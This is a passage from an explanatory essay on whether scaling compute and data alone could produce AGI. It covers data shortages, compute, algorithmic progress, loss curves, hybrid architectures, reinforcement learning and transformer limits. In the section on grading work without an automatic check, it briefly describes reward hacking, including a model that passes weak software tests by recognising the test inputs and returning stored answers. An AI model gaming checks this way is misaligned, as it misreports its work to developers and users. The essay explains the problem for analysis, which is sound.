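In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of text limits how far more hardware can reduce the loss. With only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.075 on the corrected fit, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.89. A network ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times the text, would have about the same loss.

Forecasts of when text will run out have moved later. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's companion article, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives a 90% confidence interval for the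 stock of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. That would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute and, on the corrected fit, remove about 85% of Chinchilla's removable loss. The third row of the earlier table fits within the stock of public text, but the fourth needs more than four times that stock. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given budget therefore has enough public text for roughly two successive hundredfold increases in compute over Chinchilla.

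Developers often want a model that is cheap to run, so they may train a small one for far longer than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. At that ratio, a model of only 160 billion parameters would use up the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues therefore warn that the shortage could come earlier if developers overtrain their models.

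Patel's sceptic roughly extrapolated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ operations, and so 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. He thought the gap was hopeless. With the later estimate of 300 trillion available tokens, the same assumptions mean the AI would need about 1,900 times more text than is available. That gap is still far too large for new websites to fill, but its size depends almost entirely on the 10³⁵ figure, which the sceptic himself called handwavy.

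Other sources of human language add less than people often assume. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, still images or game footage. AI Snake Oil estimates that transcribing all of it would yield far fewer tokens than Llama 3 was trained on, and that removing duplicates and low-quality material would cut the total at least tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a mistake to ask when data will "run out", because there is always more for those willing to collect it.

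A developer can also train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla runs don't show how much this helps, because each model saw each token once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a formula that counts distinct tokens and total tokens separately, and fits it to five published sets of training runs, none of which covers every combination of model size, amount of text and repetition. Repetition can't add much to the 300 trillion tokens, since that figure already allows for several passes.

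Synthetic data, which is text that models write, has no obvious limit on quantity, but a model that trains on its own unchecked output also learns its own mistakes. Patel's believer answers that a model can be an imperfect judge as long as it is better at judging solutions than at producing them. It can then write many attempts, keep the good ones and learn from those. This should work best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is less promising for much paid work, such as advising a client, where it may take years to find out whether the advice was good. Training on synthetic data also may not count as scaling alone under the strict reading. The training task is still to predict the next token, but a test that rejects bad answers adds information that collecting more of the same text would not.

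The predicted shortage has not stopped progress so far. In 2024, OpenAI employees and researchers blamed disappointing results on a lack of high-quality text, which the 2022 forecast predicted would have run out by now. But OpenAI's loss then fell faster than before. The company measures loss on its own code, and synthetic data is easiest to check for code, so the curve may be a poor guide to how models are improving on leases or nursing notes. The period in which the 2024 forecast expects the shortage has also only just begun.

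### Compute, power and money

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, apart from any gains in algorithms. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, which is one row of the earlier table, takes a little over three years. The believer's further eight orders of magnitude would take about 13 years.

Electricity supply may slow further scaling. According to a comment in the discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the recent growth in training compute should last until 2026, when individual AI companies would have one-gigawatt campuses, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. Without more efficient chips or longer training runs, the next hundredfold increase would take a hundred such campuses. Chips do improve, so fewer would be needed, but building them would still be a project on the scale of expanding a national power grid.

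Patel's believer thought that the world could afford a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before the cost reached even 1% of global output. That does not mean anyone would pay for it. Forethought notes that people would normally conclude a method was scaling badly if each visible improvement required exponentially more money. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* reports no word from inside the laboratories that the scaling laws were stopping, but it calls launching each larger generation a gamble if ordinary users cannot see the improvement. On the formula, the gamble gets worse each time, because each generation costs a hundred times as much as the last and reduces the loss by only about half as much. It could still pay off if that smaller reduction included better predictions of the words on which leases depend.

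Developers may not have to take the gamble in that form. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, another forum essay, argues that they are far more likely to find ways around shortages of data and money than to be stopped by them. Its examples of such workarounds are prompts that make a model reason step by step, synthetic data for specific kinds of problems, and mixture-of-experts networks. Only the broad reading of "alone" clearly includes all three.

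## How much progress comes from scale and how much from new methods

GPT-3 was close to a pure test of scale, because OpenAI enlarged GPT-2 and changed little else. Developers rarely work that way now. Microsoft AI (2026) calls the pretraining of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 "a simple scaling approach", but the approach emphasises repeated improvements to the architecture and the data. If "alone" is read strictly, those improvements don't count as scaling. If such improvements account for most of the recent progress, scaling alone is a poor description of how models got this good, although enough compute could still produce AGI without them.

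### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a reduction in compute. They pick a score, work out how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach it, and divide one by the other. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public version of this, in which people compete to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* attributes the third speed record to a new optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes in the parameters. It also notes that the list of records omits failed ideas, and that a trick that helps a network of 124 million parameters may not help a large one much.

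The contribution of new methods is harder to measure for leading models, because nobody uses last year's methods to train a model at this year's scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies extrapolate the scaling curve of their old methods to the new model's score to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to reach it.

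*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute required for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. The paper combines results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale, including models that never took the same tests. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Together, these trends are equivalent to increasing compute about 24-fold a year, or 4.6 doublings. Better methods account for 2.6 of those doublings, or about 56%.

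That split is a problem for the strict reading, because a developer who kept Chinchilla's 2022 methods and tried to keep up with everyone else through compute alone would have had to multiply its compute by about 24 every year. There is enough public text for roughly 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, so this developer would have run out of text in about three and a half years, before the end of 2025.

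The sixfold figure isn't fixed, however. An earlier estimate put the total saving from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this saving by testing well-known innovations in small models, but could explain less than tenfold. Other innovations, judging by published results, accounted for less than another tenfold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at a range of scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the switch to transformers.

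A new method can save a larger factor of compute at larger scales, even if the method itself doesn't change. To illustrate with invented exponents, let C be compute, measured in multiples of the budget at which the old and new methods do equally well. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^−0.10 with the old method and as C^−0.12 with the new one. The old method then needs C^1.2 to match the new one at C, so the new method saves a factor of C^0.2. That factor is 10 when C is 100,000 and 100 when C is 10 billion. Measured algorithmic progress would therefore rise tenfold between those two budgets without any new invention.

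Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

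The 12-fold gain came mainly from better text rather than more data, which would count as scaling on the strict reading. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses only about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had 9 billion. By 2025 the compilers of such collections were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model, and on the strict reading that is a new method. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

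They also warn that the 3.7-fold figure does not mean work on models was unimportant. Much of that work went into making large training runs possible, since training can become unstable or run out of memory as networks grow. A technique that prevents these problems may be indispensable for a run of 10²⁵ operations even if it saves no computation at 10¹⁹.

Some progress comes from combining more compute with better methods and can't be credited to either alone. Davidson gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the total progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The company used three times as much compute, and the 2026 methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5 when used on the 2025 budget. Together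 these explain a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 1.3 arises only because the company changed both. Measuring the methods at the new scale includes this factor in their contribution, while measuring them at the old scale leaves it to compute.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's published losses are the most direct public evidence about the strict reading. Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the 13 released models on the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, about four times the gap between GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.5. The ratio between the two rates depends on the fit, and METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and Denain work, gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår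 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Steady growth in compute can't produce such a break. Under the scaling formula, each fourfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss should fall by less each year. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow at least 4⁷-fold, or more than 16,000-fold, a year to make the loss fall seven times faster through compute alone. So either the methods improved a great deal or the compute had not been growing steadily.

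In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks both happened. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and hardware it had not been able to use. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from that month, as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the early part of the curve was unusually flat and the recent part is catching up. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, only a little over twice the earlier rate.

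Anthropic's losses give the catch-up explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR sees them falling faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If catching up caused the faster fall, a company with no backlog should show a smaller change. Anthropic still shows some change, so catching up probably doesn't explain all of it.

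Some of the acceleration may also come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some early progress and made the later fall look steeper. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so a developer can also improve the result without more compute by raising the share of code in the training data. Raschka gives that share as an example of the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. Until OpenAI adds training compute to the chart, as Raschka would like, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from scale and how much from methods.

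General capability has also not sped up to match the faster fall in loss. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own changes trend at that point. Three METR researchers hypothesize that a model's results depend both on how well the base network predicts and on how well the trained model uses a long output, for example to reason. In their account, OpenAI improved its models' use of long outputs while its loss stood still, then improved prediction, and the indices rose throughout. For the strict reading, this means that even an exceptionally good year for pretraining has not yet made the indices climb noticeably faster.

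### Anthropic's compute figures

Kaplan answered OpenAI's post in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many of them used far fewer, and that the group includes models that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic's count covers RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

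10²⁶ operations is about 320 times what GPT-3 used in 2020. A developer that had raised its compute fourfold every year since then would have reached about 4,000 times GPT-3's compute by 2026. These Claude models used less than a twelfth of that, yet they are far more useful than one would expect a 2020-style model with 320 times GPT-3's compute to be. Nobody has built such a model, so the comparison can't be exact, but the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that 320 times the compute would remove only about two-thirds of the loss that scaling can remove.

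In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. If they did, the company still relied on scale for its best results. The figure also covers only the training of one model, not the experiments behind it. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company with fewer chips would presumably have found fewer of the methods that reduce the compute needed for training.

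Models with the same loss but different abilities provide cleaner evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, according to oaoage. OpenAI's o1 matched GPT-4o's loss but scored 15.5 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A developer limited to pretraining would have had none of these gains.

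The timing of the speedup is also consistent with a change in methods. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, breaks the capability index down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If general hardware growth were responsible, both should have sped up at the same time. The comment suggests instead that each company accelerated when it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning.

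RL also depends on scale, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster trend on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but it notes that developers began using more RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't show a faster trend. A new method had given developers another way to use compute, much as the transformer did in 2017.

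The strict reading doesn't fit the history well. More compute and text were necessary, but developers gained at least as much from changing how they used them. The strict reading is harder to refute as a forecast. Anthropic's low compute shows that better methods needed less compute than scaling alone, but it doesn't prove that scaling alone would fail. Someone could still hold that GPT-3's recipe would reach the lower threshold with a million times the compute, though they would have to explain where the text would come from.

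### Whether the architecture is changing too

All of this fits the broad reading as long as the network remains a transformer. Developers have changed parts of that network, in some cases including attention itself.

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the compute needed for each token without changing attention. In Gemma 4, a token takes about 15% of the compute it would take if the network used all its parameters. Patel and Han count the technique among those that made larger scale usable.

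Text diffusion changes the training task but can still use an ordinary transformer. The developer hides some of the tokens in a passage and trains the network to restore them, so the network can use the text both before and after a hidden token. When the model writes, it can fill in many tokens per pass.

Linear attention goes further. Ordinary attention has to compare each query with every key because softmax sits between them and the values. Without softmax, the order of multiplication is free:

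(QKᵀ) V = Q (KᵀV)

The right-hand side needs no list of earlier tokens. The network keeps one table, KᵀV, adds the product of each new key and value to it, and multiplies the table by the current query to get an output. The table never grows. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, one attention head has to store this much:

| Type of layer | After 1,000 tokens | After 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
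| Full attention | 256,000 numbers | 25.6 million |
| Attention to the last 1,000 tokens | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Linear attention | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The saving can make models worse at recalling details. With full attention, a model reading a long lease can go back to the exact token that states the rent. In a fixed table, that figure shares space with everything else in the lease, so the model may not recover it exactly. State-space models, such as Mamba, face the same trade-off because they carry a fixed-size summary h from token to token. They update it by a rule of the form hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, where x is the new input and A sets how much of the old summary survives. In Mamba, the input also influences what the model keeps.

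Developers therefore tend to combine the two. Most of a hybrid's layers are fixed-memory layers, which take less compute. The rest use full attention, so the model can still retrieve details from earlier in its input. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has three fixed-memory layers for each full-attention layer.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reports a fairly controlled comparison between a transformer and a hybrid model. The transformer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, restricts attention to a sliding window in three of every four layers. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can erase an old entry in its memory before writing a new one. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. Because the models are about the same size, each token takes about the same compute, so the hybrid needed roughly half the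 training compute to reach that accuracy.

A twofold gain is a good result for one change, but the field's efficiency improves sixfold a year, so it gains that much in under five months. The change looks like another efficiency improvement, and nothing yet suggests that it provides an ability transformers lack. Some caution is needed, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, and a test at 7 billion parameters may miss a similar advantage.

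Whether Olmo Hybrid is a transformer depends on the definition. A quarter of its layers use attention over all of the earlier text. Only a sixth (5 of 30) do in Gemma 4, which is accepted as a transformer, so it would be odd to exclude Olmo Hybrid because of its other layers. A workable test for the broad definition is whether the network still depends on attention to find things in its text. If a developer could remove the attention layers and lose almost nothing, the network would no longer count as a transformer. A pure state-space model has no attention layers, so if one became the first AGI while transformers stalled, the people who bet on transformers would have been wrong.

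## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI used RL to train o1 to reason at length before answering. o1 predicted text no better than GPT-4o, but it scored far higher on general capability. Only the broad reading of "alone" allows this training. Like training on synthetic data, it works best where a program can check the answer. To reach either AGI threshold this way, a developer needs the skills to carry over to work that no program can check, or another way to score that work.

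### How a model learns from scored attempts

The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as a question from a maths competition, and the model writes several attempts at it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts per problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores the attempt 1 or 0. The training algorithm then works out each attempt's advantage:

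advantage = the attempt's score − the average score of all attempts at that problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It then repeats this with other problems.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, so in principle it can find methods that no person has written down. But a score carries very little information. A 10,000-token attempt gets one pass-or-fail score, which is at most one bit, whereas in pretraining each token would have come with a correct answer. Every token in a successful attempt also gets the same credit, even if it was part of a mistaken step.

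If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of each update, and they permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. A developer can replace problems that have become too easy, but when the model never succeeds at a task, RL has no successful attempts to reinforce.

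### Longer reasoning and parallel attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write longer reasoning. The written steps let it do calculations too long for its fixed stack of layers. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes how RL let an early reasoning model make good use of about 30 times as many reasoning tokens. The extra length improved the model's results more than RL did at a fixed length. OpenAI has continued this approach, training its GPT-5.6 models to reason at length and adding a new "max" reasoning level, according to the newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

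A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will be right. But someone or something still has to pick the right one. If the task is to write a program, tests can do this. For the Portuguese lease, a person who knows both languages would have to read up to 20 translations. Taking the most common answer avoids that work, but it helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

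### How the returns to RL behave

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring what additional RL buys. They trained mainly on about 53,000 maths problems and tested on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ the pass rate at the start and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% with a model of 8 billion parameters, and B was about 2. With an invented starting point of 21%, the formula gives these values:

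| RL compute | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One third of C_mid | 25% |
| C_mid | 41% |
| 3 × C_mid | 57% |
| 10 × C_mid | 60.6% |
| 100 × C_mid | 61.0% |

Nearly all the gain comes within about a thirtyfold range, and the last tenfold increase adds less than half a percentage point. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

RL's performance ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, computing the network's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. This result suggests RL can't simply replace pretraining, because a developer who stops improving the base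 model may soon reach RL's ceiling.

Ord used OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a maths competition. For o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

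These gains added little to total training compute because RL initially used almost none of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord predicted that RL compute could grow only about tenfold more before scaling it became expensive, and that further gains would depend on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

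Ord's most pessimistic figure, 1,000,000 times more RL compute, is less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites estimates that this improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to get the figure for RL. Small errors in these conversions change the result greatly because they affect the exponent. In the forum discussion *How well does RL scale*, one commenter guessed that the gap between RL and pretraining would turn out smaller, which would mean that an equivalent improvement takes between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL compute.

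The same commenter noted that Ord's explanation was incomplete. Ord had pointed out that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, but a constant disadvantage only moves the curve to the right, without making it flatter. Ord agreed and suggested that attempts getting longer during training might explain part of the slope. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the length of attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If length keeps growing that way, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A developer could reduce this problem by limiting the length of attempts.

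Another commenter thought Ord had missed the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. The commenter asked whether the pretrained version of Grok 4, with 100 times the inference compute, would match the finished model. That seems unlikely, because a model that can't use longer reasoning well gains little from more room for it. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning useful, and that he thought most of its benefit came from this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

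Ord's estimate is for fixed methods, but better methods let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models with comparatively little compute. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that more compute alone would get today's RL to AGI.

### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

A base model might already be able to solve a problem, but do so only once in a hundred attempts. RL could make that solution common without teaching the model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

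1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time before RL. After RL, it might solve the first 80% of the time and never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal across several families of models and in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when k was small, but fewer when it was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL-trained models' reasoning abilities come from their base models and are limited by them. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, could add new ways of reasoning.

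Later experiments have weakened the general claim. Khatri and colleagues describe an unusually long RL run, ProRL, that produced solution strategies beyond the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned choice or order of problems, can also extend reasoning beyond the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the reversal on most of its tests, especially in maths, but not on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths raised its BoxNet pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

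Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's answers used a faster search through sorted lists. The base model might still have used that search if it had made a thousand attempts.

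Even pass@1024 can't show whether RL has created a new ability. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1%. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce nearly any answer. Guessing also inflates the scores. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

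RL can make a model much more useful for paid work even if it only makes existing abilities more reliable. An employer can't use a model that writes a sound contract once in 10,000 attempts, but can use one that does so every time. Yue and colleagues' result matters more for work at which the base model is unlikely to succeed even once in any practical number of attempts. RL then has no successes to reinforce unless the developer can first break the work into easier parts.

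### How far checkable tasks have gone

Mathematics suits this training because a program can check many of the answers. Jerry Tworek led the development of o1 and o3 at OpenAI. The models he helped build there can solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems, according to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with him. Proofs are harder to check than numerical answers because every step has to be right, but a program can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean.

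These results don't isolate RL's contribution, because reasoning models combine it with pretraining and long reasoning. An olympiad problem is far beyond the average person, so a model that solves one passes the lower threshold on that task. But hardly anyone is paid to solve olympiad problems, and most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean.

### Work without an automatic check

Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so a correct one is valuable even if it turns up only after a huge number of failures. The people and models that grade other work make more mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts every good draft of a contract but also accepts 5% of the bad ones. The effect on training depends on how often the model writes a good draft:

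| Good drafts among all drafts | Bad drafts among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

A grader that works well on easy contracts could therefore be almost useless on hard ones, where RL would mostly reinforce bad drafts. Parallel attempts have the same problem. If a model writes 100 drafts and only one is good, the grader will accept about five bad ones along with it.

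Training can make the grader less accurate too. Bad drafts that pass tend to share features, such as a confident tone or a long list of citations, and RL makes those features more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. This can also happen with automatic checks. For example, a model can pass weak software tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

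Developers can make grading more reliable with a rubric, a list of specific points that a person or another model marks. For the lease translation, a lawyer might include points for the correct rent, notice period and termination clause. But if the rubric has ten equally weighted points, a translation that gets only the termination clause wrong still scores 90%. The lawyer can make an error in that clause an automatic fail, but only if they foresee that it matters. Rubrics probably work best for routine jobs, where the important mistakes are known.

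Better grading would matter less if skills from checkable tasks carried over to other work. Cheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tests in other fields one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not consistently help elsewhere.

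They explain the pattern as a change in which strategies the model tends to use. RL strengthens strategies that work on many training problems, and the model then applies them to other problems that look similar. A habit of checking calculations might help with a tax return, but a habit of looking for a single correct answer could hurt when a client has to choose between two reasonable plans. This suggests that developers can't count on maths training to improve office work. The experiment is only modest evidence about leading models, because the two models had 12 billion and 14 billion parameters and went through just 200 training steps. Its tests outside maths were also mostly benchmarks, which are much easier to mark than a client's problem.

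Even if skills didn't transfer between occupations, a developer could build training tasks for one occupation after another. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter suggested that RL might give AI enough specialised skills to start preparing its own training tasks for new jobs. This approach could be enough for the lower threshold, which requires only that AI can do most paid tasks, but progress would be slow in jobs where good feedback takes a long time to get.

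Tworek made the same point in his January 2026 podcast interview. A novelist may wait years to learn how well a book sells, and a company founder may need five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was good. According to Stellar Moments, he sees "basically no limits" to improving a model on the tasks used to train it, but expects its performance on other tasks to be "probably not that great".

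Tworek once thought that scaling RL would lead directly to AGI, according to another interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He now thinks AGI also requires continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, and the ability to perceive more than text. He says current models become "hopeless" when stuck, whereas "intelligence works at the problem and probes it until it solves it". He still expected AGI by 2029. After leaving OpenAI in January 2026, he founded Core Automation, which aims to develop architectures that scale better than transformers and learning methods beyond pretraining and RL, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

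His change of mind is some evidence against the method because he helped build it, although his company depends on finding an alternative. "Hopeless" looks too strong for software, now that Claude Fable 5.2 has run engineering projects for days in Anthropic's own tests. His interest in new architectures is weaker evidence against transformers than it may seem, because he told his interviewer that transformers could still improve and that he just found entirely new designs more interesting.

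## What a transformer can compute

Some critics think the transformer's design limits what it can do, however much developers train it. They are probably right about a single pass through the network, because a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many steps in sequence. But a model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, which in principle removes most of the limit. How far a model gets in practice depends on what it learned in training and whether it catches its mistakes.

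### The limit on a single pass

A longer prompt lets a transformer do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that this fixed depth limits one pass to problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Merrill and Sabharwal consider that assumption realistic.

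TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits of simple gates, such as one that outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow up to some fixed power of the input's length, but the longest path through the circuit must not grow. TC⁰ therefore contains the problems that this many gates, working in parallel, can solve in a fixed number of steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that transformers fit this definition because they have a fixed number of layers and a circuit of fixed depth can compute each one.

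Tracking a long series of swaps probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five balls, A to E, start in places 1 to 5.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Ball A ends in place 5, but it would have ended in place 3 if the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order. A light switch is easier to track because only the number of flips matters, and a circuit can count them all at once. With swaps, each result depends on the one before. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem can arise in following a chess game, running a program or keeping track of who holds what in a story.

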